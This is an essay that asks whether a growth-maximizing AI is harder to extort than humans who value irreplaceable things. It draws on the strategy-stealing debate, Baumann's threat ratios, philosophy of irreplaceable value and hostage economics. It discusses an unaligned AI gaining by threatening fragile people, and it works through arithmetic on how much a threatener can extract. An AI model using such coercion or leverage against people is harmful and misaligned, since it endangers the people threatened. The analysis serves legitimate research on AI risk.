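# Replaceable capital, irreplaceable values and exposure to threats

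## Threats, hostages and replaceable assets

Extortion is threatening to harm someone unless they hand something over. The threatener usually loses something too by carrying out the threat, so its force comes from what the target stands to lose. That depends on what the target owns and how they value it. Parents cannot replace a child who dies the way a company can replace a warehouse that burns down.

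Two idealized agents mark the ends of this range. A growth maximizer values only the amount or growth of the resources it controls, so a new factory is as good to it as the one it replaces. A human-centered principal is a person or group, served by obedient AI systems, that wants resources but also cares about particular people, places and ways of life. If the two compete with equally capable machines, is the growth maximizer structurally harder to extort because it can rebuild whatever an enemy destroys? Writers on the long-run future of AI have mostly raised this question in passing, so much of the reasoning has to come from economics, game theory and philosophy, where scholars have studied hostages and irreplaceable things for other reasons.

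### The strategy-stealing assumption

The question grew out of an argument about whether humans could compete with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from theirs. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that such AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the rest. One might hope that humans would then end up with about 99% of the influence over the future, because they could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI.

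This works only if the strategy-stealing assumption holds, meaning that every strategy open to the AI has a counterpart that a similarly sized group of humans could use to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence" (influence that can later be used for almost any purpose). The name comes from a mathematical proof technique, which shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could have adopted it.

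The claim about the 99 groups depends on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In such a game, each player picks an action, and the players then receive non-negative shares that add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players who trade places also trade shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows everyone else's strategy. The coalition divides into k − 1 teams, each the size of the opposing minority, and each team independently draws its moves from the minority's probability distribution. By symmetry, each team has the same expected share as the minority, so the minority's expected share is at most 1/k. Setting k = 100 gives the 99% figure.

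Taylor points out one difficulty in applying this. A good move in the real world depends on a player's position, and it is not obvious what copying a rival's strategy means for someone in a different position. Threats raise two more difficulties, which follow from the definitions though Taylor does not discuss them. First, the theorem assumes symmetry, but a player who loves something breakable is not in the same position as one who doesn't. Second, it assumes a fixed total, so whatever one side loses the other gains, and neither can threaten an act that would leave both worse off. Extortion consists of such threats, so the theorem does not apply to games that include it.

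Christiano listed ways the assumption could fail. The fourth is "human fragility". An AI that wants only paperclips (the stock example of a machine with a simple and inhuman goal) could gain by threatening people or ecosystems. He adds in brackets that machine values depend on complex infrastructure, so the asymmetry may run the other way. People are fragile and their deaths would not matter to such an AI, but it would depend on chip plants and power grids, which are fragile too.

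In the comments under the post, the researcher Wei Dai complained that the word "assumption" made it sound like Christiano believed the claim was true. Christiano replied that he meant something one might assume for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the project of making it true. Wei Dai also separated the claim that humans can capture a similar amount of influence from the claim that capturing it would lead to a good outcome. People tend to conflate the two, but the difference matters for threats because a principal could come out of a conflict with its full 99% of the world's resources and still have lost the city it was fighting for.

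### Values that want only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the assumption in a public talk in San Francisco in July 2025. His version of the growth maximizer is an agent with "locust-like" values that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible, whereas a paperclip maximizer gathers resources to make something out of them. Two agents that both want to use a galaxy can agree not to waste it, but locusts might burn it to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody can bargain them out of it because burning it is what they like.

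Carlsmith also distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the values are about. He thinks biological humans will be wildly uncompetitive at almost all labor at the limit of technological progress, but human values might still compete if AI did the work on their behalf. A better machine can therefore replace the guard, but the children remain as fragile as before. Carlsmith lists the need to protect "frail biological humans" as a possible "unique vulnerability" of good values, one of several ways in which strategy-stealing could fail.

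Carlsmith does not develop the point, and two of his other remarks are reasons not to take it for granted. When an audience member asked whether such failures might hurt bad agents as easily as good ones, Carlsmith conceded that he had been free to choose the rival, and that a bad value system might also need to protect something weak. The pure growth maximizer is the rival that makes the human position look worst. He also observed that locusts have to build spaceships and probably need to be highly intelligent if they face serious competition, so they are not mindless goo. Such an agent has a lot of complicated equipment to lose, a point Christiano made in brackets.

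### When a threat is worth making

Comparing the two agents requires an account of what makes a target easy to extort. Tobias Baumann, who writes about how future conflicts could cause suffering on a vast scale, gives a simple one in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. He defines extortion relative to a "default option", roughly what an agent would have done if it were just pursuing its own interests. An extortionist threatens to make the target worse off than under the default unless the target gives up resources. Carrying out the threat usually harms the extortionist too, or at least brings no benefit. In a trade, both sides end up better off than under the default.

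Baumann admits that the notion of a default is vague, and this is a problem when the AI is a growth maximizer. Suppose an AI wants to clear a forest for solar panels and accepts payment to build elsewhere. Under this test, that is a trade, because the AI would have cleared the forest by default. If it had no use for the land and threatened to burn the trees unless it was paid, that would be extortion. The people who love the forest would have to pay about as much to save it in either case.

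His standard example, which he analyzes in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, has two people who own $10,000 each and care about money in direct proportion to its amount. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann computes three ratios:

- Alice's possible gain over her possible loss. She gains $1,000 if Bob pays and loses $500 if he refuses and she presses the button, so the ratio is 2.
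- Bob's cost of paying over the further loss he suffers if he refuses and she carries out the threat. Paying costs him $1,000 and leaves him $9,000, all of which he would lose to the button, so the ratio is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- The threat ratio, which is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice: 10,000/500, or 20.

As a rule of thumb, he expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second is below 1 and the threat ratio is above 1. The table below covers his variations on the example and fills in the ratios he leaves out.

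| Case | Alice's gain over her loss | Bob's payment over his further loss | Threat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button costs Alice $500, demand is $1,000 | 2 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Button costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 |
| Button costs Alice all her $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Demand is $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Demand is $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| Bob has a button too, which costs Alice $2,000 and himself $1,000 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4.4 |

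A terrible threat can still be useless for extortion. During the Cold War, either side could do the other enormous harm, but neither could sensibly demand money by threatening a nuclear strike. Although the demand would have been small compared with the harm, the threatener had far too much to lose because the other side would have struck back.

Baumann presents the rule as a heuristic and leaves open how a threatener would choose the size of the demand, but the rule's two conditions limit the range. If *D* is the demand, *C* is what carrying out the threat costs Alice, and *H* is the harm it does Bob, the first condition requires *D* to be larger than *C*. The second requires *D* to be smaller than *H* − *D*, which means smaller than half of *H*. In the original example, any demand between $500 and $5,000 meets both conditions. Such a demand exists whenever *H* is more than twice *C*, that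 is, whenever the threat ratio exceeds 2.

So the threat ratio deserves more attention than the other two, since Alice can adjust the demand and cannot so easily adjust what her button does. Take the last row of the table. Bob's counterthreat seems to defeat her, with a first ratio of only 0.4. But if she raises her demand to $3,000 the ratios become 1.2, about 0.38 and 4.4, and the threat passes again. By this rule a counterthreat of that size puts up the lowest demand worth making, and it does not by itself end the extortion. (Whether Bob believes that Alice would really press the button is another matter, and the ratios do not settle it.)

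### Fungible, replaceable, irreplaceable

The two agents differ in where *H* comes from, and explaining the difference requires three terms that people often use loosely. Things are fungible when any unit serves as well as any other of the same kind, as with dollars or barrels of oil. A thing is replaceable when its owner can buy or build it again, at some cost and after some delay. A large dam is not fungible, because no other dam can immediately do its job, but its owner can replace it given enough money and several years. A thing is irreplaceable when its owner values it as that particular thing, so no substitute can make up for its loss.

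Gwen Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, illustrates the last idea with a demon who destroys the Sistine Chapel. The greatest living architects and artists then build a new chapel, more impressive than the old one. The world now has at least as much artistic value as before, but there still seems to be something to mourn. Bradford traces this to properties that nothing new can acquire, such as having been painted by Michelangelo. To make a thing irreplaceable, such a property must also be part of what makes the thing valuable. Every dirty penny has a history that no other penny shares, but that history doesn't make the penny valuable.

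In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Christopher Grau (2004) imagines that a close friend leaves for another planet forever and an exact duplicate, with the same body and memories, takes over the friend's job and life. Most of us would find this disturbing, even though the duplicate has all the friend's qualities. Someone who felt nothing would be treating the friend like a toaster oven, to be replaced with a working equivalent when it breaks. G. A. Cohen similarly defended keeping valuable things in general. According to the review of his *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he favored a bias, though not an absolute one, towards keeping them even when something more valuable could take their place.

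Philosophers disagree about how far irreplaceability extends. Erich Hatala Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, argues that historically valuable things are at most contingently irreplaceable, and that they offer a connection with the past that suitable replacements can preserve. An extortionist doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a threat exploits the target's attachment and is just as effective if that attachment is a philosophical mistake.

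Bradford's distinction between personal and impersonal irreplaceable value matters more in practice. A four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator is irreplaceable to her parents but gives most other people no reason to protect it for its own sake, whereas Shakespeare's folios give everyone such a reason. Threatening the folios may therefore make far more enemies than threatening the drawing. Baumann argues more generally, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, that threatening a value becomes less attractive if several powerful agents share it and can retaliate effectively.

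Humans can have fungible values too, so the distinction between fungible and particular values is not one between machines and humans. Bradford's example of an entirely fungible value is the pleasure of a hedonist, who can make up for a dessert skipped today with one tomorrow. A person who cared only about the total amount of pleasure would, in this one respect, be more like the growth maximizer than like the parents.

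### Hostage value and prize value

The hostage value of something is how much its owner would lose if it were destroyed. Its prize value is how much a threatener would gain by getting hold of it. The economist David Friedman shows why the distinction matters in *The Hostage Problem*. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice in a month's time at ten dollars a bushel, and the seller worries that the buyer will back out. A cash deposit, which has as much prize value as hostage value, would discourage that, but it would also give the seller a reason to break the deal, keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. So the buyer leaves an eldest son as security instead. The son has only hostage value, because losing him would be dreadful for the buyer but would gain the seller nothing. His presence therefore discourages the buyer from backing out without giving the seller a reason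 to break the deal.

Werner Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) puts the same idea into a simple game-theoretic model. A hostage keeps the giver honest when they would lose more by forfeiting it than they could gain by cheating. In the basic version, this works even though the hostage is worth nothing to the holder. Raub credits the economist Oliver Williamson with stressing, in 1985, that a hostage's value to the giver differs from its value to the holder.

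A hostage's value depends on how much the owner cares about it, so the holder can misjudge it. In the Norse myth that Friedman retells, the wolf Fenrir lets the gods bind him only because the god Tyr has put a hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee. But the gods care more about binding Fenrir than about saving Tyr's hand. King Stephen of England made the same mistake when he held John Marshal's son hostage, and John replied that he could make more sons.

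These hostages were volunteered to secure a bargain, whereas an extortionist picks the target's hostages without asking. The distinction between hostage value and prize value still applies, and it shows that an extortionist can threaten one thing and demand another. A kidnapper threatens a child, who has enormous hostage value, and asks for money, which has prize value. Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* describes a safe target named Bob, who has a doctorate instead of money. Even if Alice had a button that would annul the degree and wipe all memory of it, she couldn't extort him, because he has nothing she wants. A human-centered principal rich enough to compete with a growth maximizer lacks this protection, because it owns computers and energy that a rival would like to have and loves people whom a rival could hurt.

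Most of the growth maximizer's assets have both kinds of value. A threatener who blows up a data center they could have seized therefore loses what they would have gained by taking it, and that loss is part of *C*. Such assets attract theft at least as much as threats, while a thief would gain little from a village or a child's drawing.

Measuring hostage value reveals a weakness in the threat ratio that doesn't show in the Alice and Bob example. The ratio divides Bob's loss by Alice's, which makes sense only if both losses are in the same unit. Baumann's first two ratios avoid this problem because each compares one party's gains or losses with that same party's losses. Dollars work well enough as a unit when both people care only about dollars, but there is no natural unit for comparing an AI's loss of a thousand processors with a town's loss of its cathedral. One workable substitute is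 the most that the target would pay to prevent the loss.

Measured that way, the hostage value of a replaceable asset is at most the price of a new one plus whatever the owner loses while waiting for it. Suppose Alice's button destroys a machine that Bob can replace at once for $1,500, and everything else stays the same. *H* falls from $10,000 to $1,500. Her demand for $1,000 now fails the second test, because the ratio of his payment to his further loss is 1,000/500, or 2, and he has much less reason to pay. Bob's ability to replace the machine cuts what Alice can demand from almost $5,000 to less than $750, but he is not immune, since a demand for $700 still passes all three tests. Delay raises the maximum hostage value, so if the new machine takes a year to arrive, a year's lost output is added to the $1,500. A child cannot be replaced at any price, and the only limit on what the parents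 would pay may be how much they have.

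## The view that replaceable assets make an agent harder to extort

If someone threatens to smash a machine unless its owner pays, the owner can refuse and buy another if the machine is smashed. A growth maximizer wants its property only as a means to growth, so in principle it can treat everything it owns this way. Christiano's worry about human fragility and Carlsmith's remark about a "unique vulnerability" both suggest that this gives it an advantage over people who love things they can't replace. Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith worked out how large the advantage would be, but simple arithmetic gives a rough idea.

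### The replacement-cost cap

Suppose a growth maximizer with wealth of 1,000 is sure that an enemy will destroy one of its plants unless it pays. A new plant costs 10, and the agent would lose another 2 in output while building it. If it refuses to pay and rebuilds, it ends up with 988. It should therefore pay at most 12, however terrifying the attack, and less if the plant isn't worth rebuilding. A company with good backups is in much the same position when criminals lock its files.

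Now imagine a human-centered principal with the same wealth, who would give anything to save a certain town. If it refuses a threat to the town, it keeps its 1,000 and loses the town. If it pays everything, it is penniless and the town survives, which it prefers. The threatener can therefore demand up to 1,000, about 83 times as much as the plant would bring in, along with anything else the principal can hand over, such as a password or a promise to stay out of a market. (A prudent principal would try to keep something back, because with nothing left it couldn't defend the town against the next threat.)

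The cap affects which threats are worth making. By Baumann's rule of thumb, the payment has to be larger than what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If the enemy would lose 20 in equipment and retaliation by attacking a well-guarded plant, no payment that the owner would agree to is large enough. A threat against the town easily meets this condition, even if the attack would cause the enemy the same loss. A growth maximizer might therefore face fewer threats, as well as paying less when it gives in. The cap doesn't prevent an enemy from bombing the plant to slow down a competitor, but that is war rather than extortion.

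Doubt about the threat also helps the growth maximizer more than the principal. Suppose both think there is an even chance that the enemy is bluffing, and are certain that payment would end the threat. The growth maximizer's expected loss from refusing falls from 12 to 6, and so does the most it should pay. If the principal cares about the town as much as it would care about wealth of 5,000, an even chance of losing the town is as bad as losing 2,500. That is more than the 1,000 it owns, so it would still hand over everything. It would keep some of its wealth only if it thought the chance of an attack was below one in five.

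### Mill on the reproduction of capital

A cap of 12 depends on capital being cheap to replace. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill argued that people constantly replace it anyway, because tools wear out, factories use up their materials and workers eat the food set aside for them. Capital therefore lasts from one age to the next "not by preservation, but by perpetual reproduction". Mill thought that people had produced most of England's wealth, by value, within the previous twelve months, and that hardly any of the country's productive capital was ten years old, apart from farmhouses, factories and a few ships and machines.

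Mill contrasted this with Westminster Abbey, which had stood for centuries, and the Pyramids, which had stood for thousands of years. Neither had a productive use. He thought that few industrial structures other than bridges and aqueducts lasted so long, and that it wasn't good economy to build industrial structures solidly enough to be permanent. The contrast matters for extortion because someone who threatened to destroy the Abbey would be threatening something that people meant to keep, while the owner of a steam engine expects to scrap it sooner or later.

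Mill used this idea to explain why countries recover so quickly from wars and earthquakes. An enemy burns or carries off nearly everything movable, and a few years later life is much as it was before. He argued that the inhabitants would soon have used up most of what the enemy destroyed and would have had to replace it anyway. They lose only the chance to live off the old stock while they produce the new.

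If Mill is right, the cap is often lower than the price of a new plant would suggest. Suppose the plant that costs 10 lasts for ten years and is eight years old when the enemy threatens it. The owner was going to spend 10 on a new one in two years, so an attack would only bring that expense forward. Ignoring interest, the owner would lose two years of the old plant's life, worth 2, and another 2 in output during the rebuilding, so it should now pay at most 4.

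Mill thought recovery depends mainly on whether the population survives, though the survivors also need their skills, their land and enough food to keep working. He was reasoning from general principles, and how fast bombed cities have actually rebuilt is a separate question. His conditions also apply to extortion, though he wasn't writing about it. A threat to what an owner needs for rebuilding is much more serious than a threat to one plant, because an owner who loses only the plant can build another.

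He also compared the growth of capital to that of a population, which increases because births outnumber deaths, even though every individual dies. This describes capital well. But if an enemy killed half the people in a town and the population recovered within thirty years, a census would show no lasting loss, while the parents of the dead would not regard their children as replaced.

### Valuing a particular thing

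G. A. Cohen's bias towards keeping existing valuable things helps explain what the census misses. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) described two ways of valuing something that go beyond the amount or type of value it contains. Someone may value a cathedral as that particular cathedral, and not just for the amount of beauty it contains. They may also value something because of its connection with them, as a woman might value her father's watch.

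Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of an owner who happily lets a fine statue be destroyed to make a slightly better one. Cohen complained that such an owner treats the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". Nebel contrasts this with money. Someone picks up a $10 bill that a stranger dropped, just as another $10 bill flies out of their own pocket and into the stranger's hands. Neither of them has anything to regret. A growth maximizer would likewise have no regret about losing a factory if it gained an equally valuable one.

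Cohen's bias can be connected with the replacement-cost cap because it has a size. Ralf Bader, who reviewed Cohen's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, writes the bias as an inequality. One should replace an existing thing only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is the thing's value in itself, Δ(*x*) is the extra value it has as that particular thing, and *y* is the value of the replacement. If a statue is worth 100 in itself and another 30 as that particular statue, its owner should turn down a replacement worth 120 and accept one worth 131.

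Bader was discussing voluntary swaps, but the inequality also has a consequence for threats. Suppose an enemy destroys the statue and the owner can have an equally good one made for 10, losing 2 in the meantime. The new statue makes up for the 100, but the owner still loses the old one's particular value, Δ, of 30. If all figures are in the same unit as the owner's wealth, the owner should pay at most 10 + 2 + 30 = 42 to save the original. For the growth maximizer, Δ is always 0, so it should pay at most 12. For parents whose child is in danger, Δ may be larger than anything they could hand over.

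An irreplaceable thing gives a threatener leverage only if its owner thinks she has reason to preserve it, and not merely a duty not to destroy it. Someone who believed only that she must never knock down a cathedral herself could refuse every demand with a clear conscience, since the threatener would be the one knocking it down. Cohen's conservatives can't rely on this defence. Bader notes that Cohen's view sometimes requires people to preserve things, and a person who has reason to preserve a cathedral has reason to pay a threatener to spare it.

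People differ in how much they value particular things, and this can change how large a ransom they would pay. Grau gives the example of the wealthy owners of a dog named Missy, who wanted to clone her in a $2.3 million research project so that they could go on loving what was lovable about her in a new dog. Some critics called them too sentimental. Grau replies that they weren't sentimental enough, because they seemed ready to transfer their love to a copy. If a copy would really have satisfied them, they would have been harder to extort, because a dognapper couldn't have got much more out of them than the price of another clone.

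Even a collector of old and precious things may not mind which of them they own. Grau's example is someone who values the guitars that Jimi Hendrix played and would freely exchange one for another. That collector has less to fear from a threat to smash one guitar than someone who loves the Woodstock guitar in particular. Grau thinks people who love each other are irreplaceable to each other because of their shared history, which the duplicate friend in his thought experiment lacks.

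So better technology may widen the gap between the two agents. If robots could rebuild the plant almost at once for 2, the growth maximizer's cap would fall from 12 to about 2. The same robots could build an identical town, and perhaps in some distant future fill it with identical people, but this wouldn't satisfy a principal who loved the original residents.

### The same factories, and a town as well

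Comparing one plant with a whole town leaves out the growth maximizer's other plants, which it also depends on. But the principal needs plants too. If the principal copies its rival's strategy, as the strategy-stealing argument recommends, it ends up with the same capital. An enemy can then make every threat against that capital that it could have made against the growth maximizer's, and can also threaten the town.

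Total exposure depends on how many threats the enemy can make at once. With a single threat, it will pick the most valuable target, so it can demand 12 from the growth maximizer and up to 1,000 from the principal. If it has enough weapons to threaten fifty plants together, and the losses add, it can demand up to 600 from the growth maximizer. It can still demand everything the principal has by including the town. In either case, the principal is at least as exposed as the growth maximizer, however fragile the plants are. Christiano is right that machines depend on fragile infrastructure, but this doesn't help the principal if both sides depend on the same infrastructure.

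Paying also involves a different trade-off for each agent. A growth maximizer that pays to save a plant gives up capital to keep capital, so it has no reason to give up more than it keeps. The principal wanted capital partly for the town's sake, so spending it to save the town may serve the purpose it wanted the capital for.

One objection is that the principal might mind losing capital less than its rival does, but this wouldn't make it less likely to pay. An agent that wants only growth cares about every unit, whereas people who already have all they need may hardly notice whether they lose a plant worth 12 or make a payment of 12. A better objection is that the two agents won't own the same things. A principal that spends part of its wealth on the town has fewer plants for anyone to threaten, though it also grows more slowly and has fewer resources for its defense.

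### John Marshal and King Stephen

The baron John Marshal tried to escape a threat by announcing that his son was replaceable. In 1152, during a civil war over the English crown, King Stephen besieged a castle at Newbury that John was holding for Stephen's rival, the Empress Matilda. John asked for time to get her permission to surrender and handed over his son William, who was about five years old, as security. He then used the time to fill the castle with men and supplies. When Stephen returned and threatened to hang the boy, John replied that he didn't care about the child. He said, in the translation given by Elizabeth Chadwick in *Anvils and Hammers*, that he "still had the anvils and hammers to produce even finer ones".

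This was unusual even then. The historian Thomas Asbridge, quoted in Get History's *William Marshal*, says that giving one's children as hostages was commonplace in western Europe, but forsaking a child for military advantage was not. It also put William at risk, because a hostage was in imminent danger if the person who gave him broke their word, according to the Magna Carta Project.

John was in effect invoking the replacement-cost cap. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* describes a hypothetical couple who are offered a chance to exchange their small child, Ada, for a very similar child, Eva, who has all the qualities they value in Ada. Most parents would find the offer monstrous. John claimed to be a father who would accept it. If that was true, the worst Stephen could threaten him with was the trouble of raising another boy.

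It probably wasn't true. Chadwick points out that the speech survives in only one source, a poem of about 20,000 lines meant for William's family and celebrating his life. "Marshal" was another word for a blacksmith, so the anvils and hammers may be the poet's pun. The poem also mentions a servant who went to spy on Stephen's camp because the family feared for William's safety. Chadwick thinks John was gambling with his son's life because every day he held out gave Matilda's side more time to defend Wallingford, a more important castle.

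The reply did not make William any safer either. According to the poem, it made Stephen so angry that he ordered his men to take the boy to the gallows. William, who had no idea what was happening, asked the Earl of Arundel for his javelin, and Stephen was so charmed that he couldn't go through with the hanging. The extortion failed, since John kept the castle for a while longer, but his son survived because the king was soft-hearted.

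If John loved William, he was pretending to have the values of a growth maximizer, and Stephen had good reason to doubt him. A growth maximizer threatened with the loss of an ordinary factory could give the same answer and mean it. Its advantage comes from not caring which factory it has, and a parent can't gain that advantage just by claiming not to care which child they have.

### Irreplaceable is not priceless

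The town in the arithmetic example was an extreme case, because the principal would have given anything to save it. Most irreplaceable things are worth much less than that to their owners. The parents who keep their daughter's drawing on the refrigerator may still refuse to sell their house to get it back from a thief. If they would give up at most 5 for the drawing, it gives a threatener less leverage than the plant did. Cohen called conservatism "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up some value to keep the things that have it. But the bias he defends isn't absolute, so there is a limit to what they should give up.

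People can also value something without wanting to preserve it for as long as possible. Nebel gives the example of a sandcastle, which someone may be sorry to lose even though they have no reason to make it last forever. Threatening to kick it over an hour before the tide comes in would give an extorter little leverage.

Replaceable things can also be vital. One tank of air is as good as another to a diver, and any dive shop sells more. But someone who controlled the valve while the diver was thirty meters down could still demand everything the diver owned, because the replacement would arrive too late. The cap on what a threat can extract still applies in this case, but it is high.

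The same can happen to a growth maximizer. Suppose the plant that costs 10 to rebuild makes a part that all the agent's other plants need, and the agent would lose 900 in output before a new one was ready. It should pay up to 910 to save the plant, even though the plant is perfectly replaceable. A threat to fifty ordinary plants could be just as serious if the owner needs some of them to rebuild the others, because the total loss would then be more than fifty times 12.

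The force of a threat depends on the size of the loss, and fungibility matters only because it affects that size. Losing a replaceable asset is a small loss if the replacement is cheap and arrives in time. The view that a growth maximizer is harder to extort is therefore strongest when its enemies can reach only a few ordinary plants, and weakest when they can reach one that everything else depends on.

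## The view that a growth maximizer has as much to lose

A growth maximizer can rebuild a plant, but only with materials and labor that would otherwise have gone into a new one. Christiano hinted at this kind of weakness in an aside about infrastructure, but he did not argue that a growth maximizer has as much to lose as people do. There are four economic arguments for that conclusion. Most come from work on contracts and mines, and there is a good reply to each.

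### Losing ground to a rival

Suppose two growth maximizers hold 50 units of capital each and both grow at 25% a year. An enemy destroys 20 of one agent's units. The damaged agent is back at 50 after about 2.3 years, but by then its rival has about 83. The attack cuts the damaged agent's share of their combined capital from 50% to 37.5%, and the share stays there as long as both grow at the same rate. The gap between them widens from 20 units at the time of the attack to about 186 ten years later.

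Mill's observation that countries recover quickly from war should not reassure an agent in a race, because Mill was comparing a country with its own past and the agent has to compare itself with its rival. If two agents are competing for unclaimed land or galaxies, and each gets a share proportional to its capital, the damaged one ends up with 37.5% of the prize however thoroughly it has rebuilt.

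The reply is that the ransom would have grown too. Handing over 20 units leaves the agent with 30, just as the attack does, and ten years later it is missing the same 186 units. So it should pay at most 20 to prevent the attack. Compound growth makes the loss permanent but no larger relative to the payment. A human-centered principal with the same 50 units would lose the same share, so the example gives no reason to think the growth maximizer is worse off than that principal.

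If the threatener is the rival itself, caring about market share makes the agent harder to extort. Paying 20 would leave it with 30 units against the rival's 70, a 30% share. Refusing and being attacked would leave it with 30 against 50, or 37.5%. The most it should pay is 12.5, since that also leaves it with 37.5%. If the rival would use up 5 units of its own in the attack, refusing leaves 30 against 45, or 40%, and the maximum payment falls to 10. Only a threatener outside the race, who would spend the payment on something else, could still extort 20.

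All this assumes that both agents grow at the same percentage rate whatever their size. If large agents run out of good sites and slow down, the damaged agent gradually catches up. If larger agents grow faster because they can outbid smaller ones for scarce equipment, the damaged agent falls further behind, but a payment of 20 would have set it back just as far.

### Wanting nothing but capital

People can have enough money, but a growth maximizer values its last unit of capital as much as its first. Suppose a principal's satisfaction from wealth *W* is *W*/(*W* + 100), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. With wealth of 900 its satisfaction is 0.9, and with 450 it is about 0.82. Losing half its wealth reduces the principal's satisfaction by about 9%, while a growth maximizer loses half of everything it cares about. An enemy who can destroy capital but can't reach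 the people or places the principal loves would seem to have far more power over the maximizer.

The two percentages are not really comparable, however. Baumann notes in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* that utility functions, which score how much an agent wants each outcome, are defined only up to a positive affine transformation. Multiplying all of an agent's scores by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of its choices. If we add 1 to the principal's scores, perhaps to count a town that is safe in either case, they become 1.9 and 1.82. The loss is now about 4% of the principal's satisfaction, though it would make the same decisions about money.

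A better test is how much capital each agent would give up. If both are sure that the enemy will destroy 450 units, both should pay up to 450. Their limits differ if both think that payment would end the matter but that there is an even chance the enemy is bluffing. The maximizer's expected loss from refusing is 225, so it should pay at most 225. For the principal, refusing is a gamble between satisfaction of 0.9 and 0.82, with an average of about 0.86. A guaranteed 610 units would satisfy it equally, so it should pay up to 290.

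This is ordinary risk aversion, the reason people insure their houses at more than the average cost of a fire. It reverses the argument's conclusion when a threat to capital is uncertain and the threatener wants capital in return, because the agent that can have enough is then easier to extort than the maximizer. That agent is also easier to deter. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that making all future agents sufficiently vulnerable or risk-averse could discourage them from threatening each other. An even chance of losing 450 units to retaliation would be as bad for the principal as a certain loss of 290, but only as bad for the maximizer as a certain loss of 225.

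The argument works much better when the enemy wants something other than capital. Suppose it threatens to destroy half of the target's wealth unless the target abandons a town, and suppose the town's safety is worth 0.5 to the principal on the same scale as its satisfaction from wealth. The principal would lose 0.5 by giving in and 0.08 by refusing, so it should refuse. The maximizer would give up any town, promise or principle that was worth less to it than 450 units of capital. People who have enough money to live on and care about something else can be very hard to coerce by threatening their wealth.

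The principal does need enough to live on. At low levels of wealth, its satisfaction rises almost linearly with wealth, so a principal with only 20 units would protect them nearly as strongly as the maximizer does. If its wealth keeps the town safe, losing half of that wealth may also endanger the town.

### Assets that other people want

Baumann's list of preparations that a potential target might make includes accumulating resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, and not accumulating flexible ones, such as money. A growth maximizer does the reverse. A threatener could use what Christiano called "flexible influence" just as flexibly, so an agent that owns nothing else is worth robbing and extorting.

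The economist Oliver Williamson examined what happens when a hostage is also valuable to whoever holds it. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, looked at how companies use the economic equivalent of hostages to make their promises believable, and he elaborated on the analysis in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In his model, a buyer orders goods from a supplier, who has to invest in specialized equipment before knowing whether the buyer will go through with the purchase. The buyer posts a hostage, which it loses if it cancels. The price at which the supplier breaks even is

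*p* = *v* + (*k* − *mah*)/(1 − *m*)

where *v* is the cost of making the goods, *k* is the money sunk in the equipment and *m* is the chance that the buyer cancels. The hostage is worth *h* to the buyer and *ah* to the supplier, where *a* is between 0 and 1. So *h* is its hostage value and *ah* is its prize value.

Suppose the equipment costs $10, making the goods costs another $20, and the buyer will be able to resell them for between $0 and $100, with every price equally likely. If the hostage is $10 in cash, *a* is 1 and the supplier can charge $30. That price covers both costs if the buyer completes the order, and if the buyer cancels, the supplier keeps the $10, which covers the equipment. If the hostage is worth $10 to the buyer but nothing to the supplier, the supplier has to charge about $33 to make up for cancellations, so cash looks like the ideal hostage.

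Williamson gives several reasons why it often isn't. A supplier who would profit from keeping the hostage may provoke the buyer into cancelling, by keeping to the letter of the contract and cooperating as little as possible. It may also claim to have bought equipment that it never bought. Hence his advice to a king who cherishes two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage to show that he is a good risk: he should offer "the ugly one". Losing her would hurt him just as much, and Williamson takes it that her captor would be less tempted to keep her. (The advice suits a king who only has to prove his good faith. A supplier who also wants compensation for cancelled orders will prefer a hostage that it values.)

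Modern employees face a similar choice. Raub describes one who signs a contract to repay the cost of his training if he quits, and another who buys a house close to his job. Both make it expensive for themselves to leave. The employer would benefit from the repayment but not from the second employee's moving costs.

A growth maximizer owns almost nothing that is valuable to it but worthless to others. Nearly all its assets are like the cash deposit, so other parties have a reason to keep what it pledges and to seize what it leaves unguarded.

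This is a serious weakness, but mostly to theft and conquest, and a principal that has kept pace with the growth maximizer has just as many data centers to steal. The things the principal loves may be worth little to anyone else, but that does little to protect them, because a threatener can sell them back to the principal. Shortland (2016), who studies trade between criminals and legitimate businesses, observes that the original owners of stolen assets may value them more than anyone else does, and gives hostages as an example.

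Dewan (2026), a paper on Jewish law, starts from the same fact, that a community will pay more to free one of its members than the captive would be worth in any market. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, forbids this, and the Talmud gives two possible reasons, the burden on the community's finances and the fear that ransoms invite further captures. In Dewan's model, a cap on ransoms works better than either a ban or unlimited payment. The rule limits what a community may pay for people it can't replace, even when mercy would lead it to pay more. A growth maximizer doesn't need such a law for an ordinary factory, because it has no reason to pay more than the price of a new one.

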